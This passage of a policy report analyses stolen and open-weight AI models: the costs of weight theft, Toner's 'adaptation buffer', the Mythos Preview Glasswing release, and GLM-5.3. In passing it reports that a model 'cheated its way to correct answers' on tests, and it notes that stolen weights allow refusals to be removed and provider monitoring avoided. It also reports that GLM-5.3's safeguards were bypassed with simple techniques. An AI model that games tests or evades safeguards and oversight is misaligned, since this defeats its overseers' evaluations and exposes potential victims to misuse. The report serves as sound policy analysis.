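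The table shows the sales at risk, but a leak might cost the developer far less, partly because large companies have legal reasons to avoid stolen weights. Nobody has measured how a leak affects a model's sales the way Volckmann did for games. Meta wasn't selling LLaMA when it leaked, and the leaked Mistral model was an old one.

Anyone who runs the stolen model also has to supply the hardware. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. At $3 per chip-hour, those chips cost $39 an hour, or about $340,000 a year. For most customers, paying the developer would be cheaper. A criminal group could rent the chips for a few days at a time, so hardware costs protect the developer's sales better than they prevent misuse. Even hobbyists may not have to wait long for similar abilities, because Epoch found in 2025 that models small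 enough for a home graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

A rival developer that already has chips and is six months behind gains up to six months by stealing the newest model as soon as it is finished. If it steals the model three months later, it gains up to three months, and after six it gains nothing because its own model is just as good. Protection that lasts six months would therefore preserve the whole lead over this rival. But the six months start when the model finishes training, which may be well before it goes on sale.

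This calculation treats the weights as a finished product, but a rival can also train them further, which could save it the most expensive part of building its next model. A rival with fewer chips or weaker researchers would fall behind again unless it also stole the next model. Brundage notes that most AI hardware runs models rather than training them, so a country short of chips could use stolen weights only on a limited scale.

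### Danger after a model falls behind

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack. By December, OpenAI's models could do considerably more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of a better-protected network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a route for them to find. Mythos Preview was no longer at the frontier, but it could still attack a small, weakly defended network as well as in April.

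Such attacks are cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the results don't show that either model could take over a well-defended company. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have used the models this way. But someone who stole the weights could remove the model's refusals and would face none of the provider's monitoring.

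Nobody can take back a leaked model. AISI makes the same point about open-weight models, calling their risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". A leaked model becomes less dangerous only as its potential targets improve their defences, which can take years.

A leak causes only part of the danger that follows it. If an equally capable open-weight model would have been released six months later anyway, attackers would have gained the same ability then. Keeping the original weights secure would have given potential victims those six months to prepare, so for misuse, the value of a delay depends on how much they can do in that time.

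### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She was responding in 2025 to proposals to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely by tracking chips, securing weights and adding safeguards.

Toner objects that misuse requires a fixed level of model ability. Training the best model will keep getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few companies that do it. But a criminal who wants to hack a power grid only needs a model that is good enough, and building one costs less every year. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually anyone with a large plot of land would have enough in the soil, and governments would have to watch more and more people with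 less and less success.

Toner would use the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best available models into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. She supports temporarily delaying the release of dangerous models because it lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts would also help, since people could start preparing earlier. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already proposed adaptation as a complement to restrictions, which they expected to become less feasible as more companies built advanced models.

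The benefit of a buffer depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that each month they repair a fraction r of the weaknesses that remain. After m months they have repaired

share repaired = 1 − (1 − r)^m

If defenders repair 10 percent of the remaining weaknesses each month, a five-month delay lets them repair 41 percent before attackers get the model. If they repair 2 percent each month, they repair less than 10 percent in that time. Assuming every weakness is equally dangerous, the delay would prevent about four times as much harm in the first case, even if the developer secured its weights equally well in both.

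Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or that operators of critical infrastructure may find it extremely difficult to overhaul their security. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument doesn't cover the danger of an AI system escaping human control, which she thinks people have much less experience adapting to.

Anderljung and Hazell put more weight on restrictions in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, where they expect limits on access to some abilities to become increasingly necessary as models improve. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take nearly the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think restrictions can provide a delay of a few months at most, and that enforcing them for longer would require controlling open-weight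 releases and even paid access to capable models. A society that relied on such restrictions might be badly exposed if a breakthrough suddenly made capable models cheap to train.

They also explain why governments might waste the time. Preparing schools, hospitals and power companies takes money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, which they think the US government handles badly. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler because the president can do it alone.

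### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried a limited delay of this kind. On 7 April 2026 it announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programmer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explaining that it was meant to give the software industry time to prepare.

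About 50 organisations took part in Project Glasswing at first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The participants quickly found flaws in their own software, including more than 10,000 serious ones by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

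Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers for repairs, was harder to fix. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6 percent to be real and 62.4 percent to be serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but some maintainers had so many reports that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

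Other developers were already catching up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own servers and could still monitor users. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a warning from AISI's Andrew Strait that open models might soon match Mythos Preview.

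Zhipu released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. In one of Anthropic's own tests, the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to attack a component of the Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in a post for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. The team could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts with simple techniques.

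If they are right, the buffer lasted about four months. But GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview only on some tasks. Barry's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete only 3 of 13 attack scenarios, though that was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Anthropic also competes with Zhipu, so it has reasons to emphasise the danger.

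The public record suggests that maintainers fixed few open-source flaws during the buffer. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, tracked Anthropic's public list in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The list showed 202 flaws as fixed on 8 September and 217 on 2 November. By the later date, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings in total.

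These counts leave out many repairs. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the whole list shows as fixed. Anthropic acknowledged that maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work, about twice as many as the list shows as fixed.

Many findings had to wait to be checked. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 8 October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic then began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, reviewed 34 reports. He rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to decide on the other nine.

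VulnCheck knew of only two of the 442 flaws being used in attacks, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The low count could also mean that the project worked, because defenders learned of the flaws before attackers did. The count can't settle the question, since it leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed.

A published fix can also help attackers until users install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had fixed in its public code but not yet in users' browsers. A buffer therefore has to last until the fixes reach the computers at risk. Larger companies may install them in time, but an organisation without security staff may still be vulnerable when the buffer ends.

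### Biological misuse

Defences against biological attacks can take much longer to build. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, but the first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, even with enormous funding. Manufacturing and distributing them took longer. A buffer of four to seven months would be too short to develop a similar vaccine after a warning.

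Toner suggests preparations that don't require knowing which disease will appear, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and drugs that work against many viruses. She presents these as a sketch because she isn't a biosecurity expert. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. AISI measured the lag of open-weight models only for hacking, so we can't tell from its figures when that buffer will end.

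AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models had already far surpassed PhD-level experts in some areas of chemistry and biology and were getting better at helping people during laboratory work.

But a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which a stolen weight file doesn't supply. Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on these physical steps, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These controls would work regardless of which model, if any, the attacker used. A leaked model might therefore be less immediately dangerous in biology than in hacking, but defenders would need much longer to reduce the danger.

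### Whether restrictions slow defenders

Keeping a model from attackers usually keeps it from many defenders too. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI "need access to models with comparable capabilities", as quoted by CBS News. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but said openness lets more people find and repair flaws. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all received Mythos Preview in April, so they already had an advantage most defenders lacked.

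Hugging Face gave the signatories a good example the same month. It used open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on closed models hindered its work, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

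Security engineers have faced a similar problem before. Conger quotes the researcher Richard Barnes on fuzzers, tools that feed a program unusual inputs to make it fail. About a decade ago, fuzzers made it much easier to break into online systems, until technology companies began running them on their own software and eventually prevented most of the attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan add that defenders had the advantage of better access to the systems they were testing. But they acknowledge that earlier changes of this kind did serious damage at first, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

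Critics of openness doubt that defenders can adapt fast enough. Papadatos, whom The Next Web quotes in reply to Delangue, says a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign the letter. He rejected the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite "at least as likely".

Hugging Face's experience is a reason to give defenders better access, which providers can do without publishing the weights. A provider can loosen the safeguards for defenders whose identity it has checked, and Anthropic has a programme that does this for security professionals. However, approval takes time, and a company under attack may need help that day. An open-weight model already on its machines works immediately and keeps the company's data private.

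The letter's argument also applies less well to stolen weights than to a planned release. Criminals would use a leaked model, but a hospital or a software company probably wouldn't dare to. If a state stole the weights and kept them secret, defenders wouldn't know they needed to prepare.
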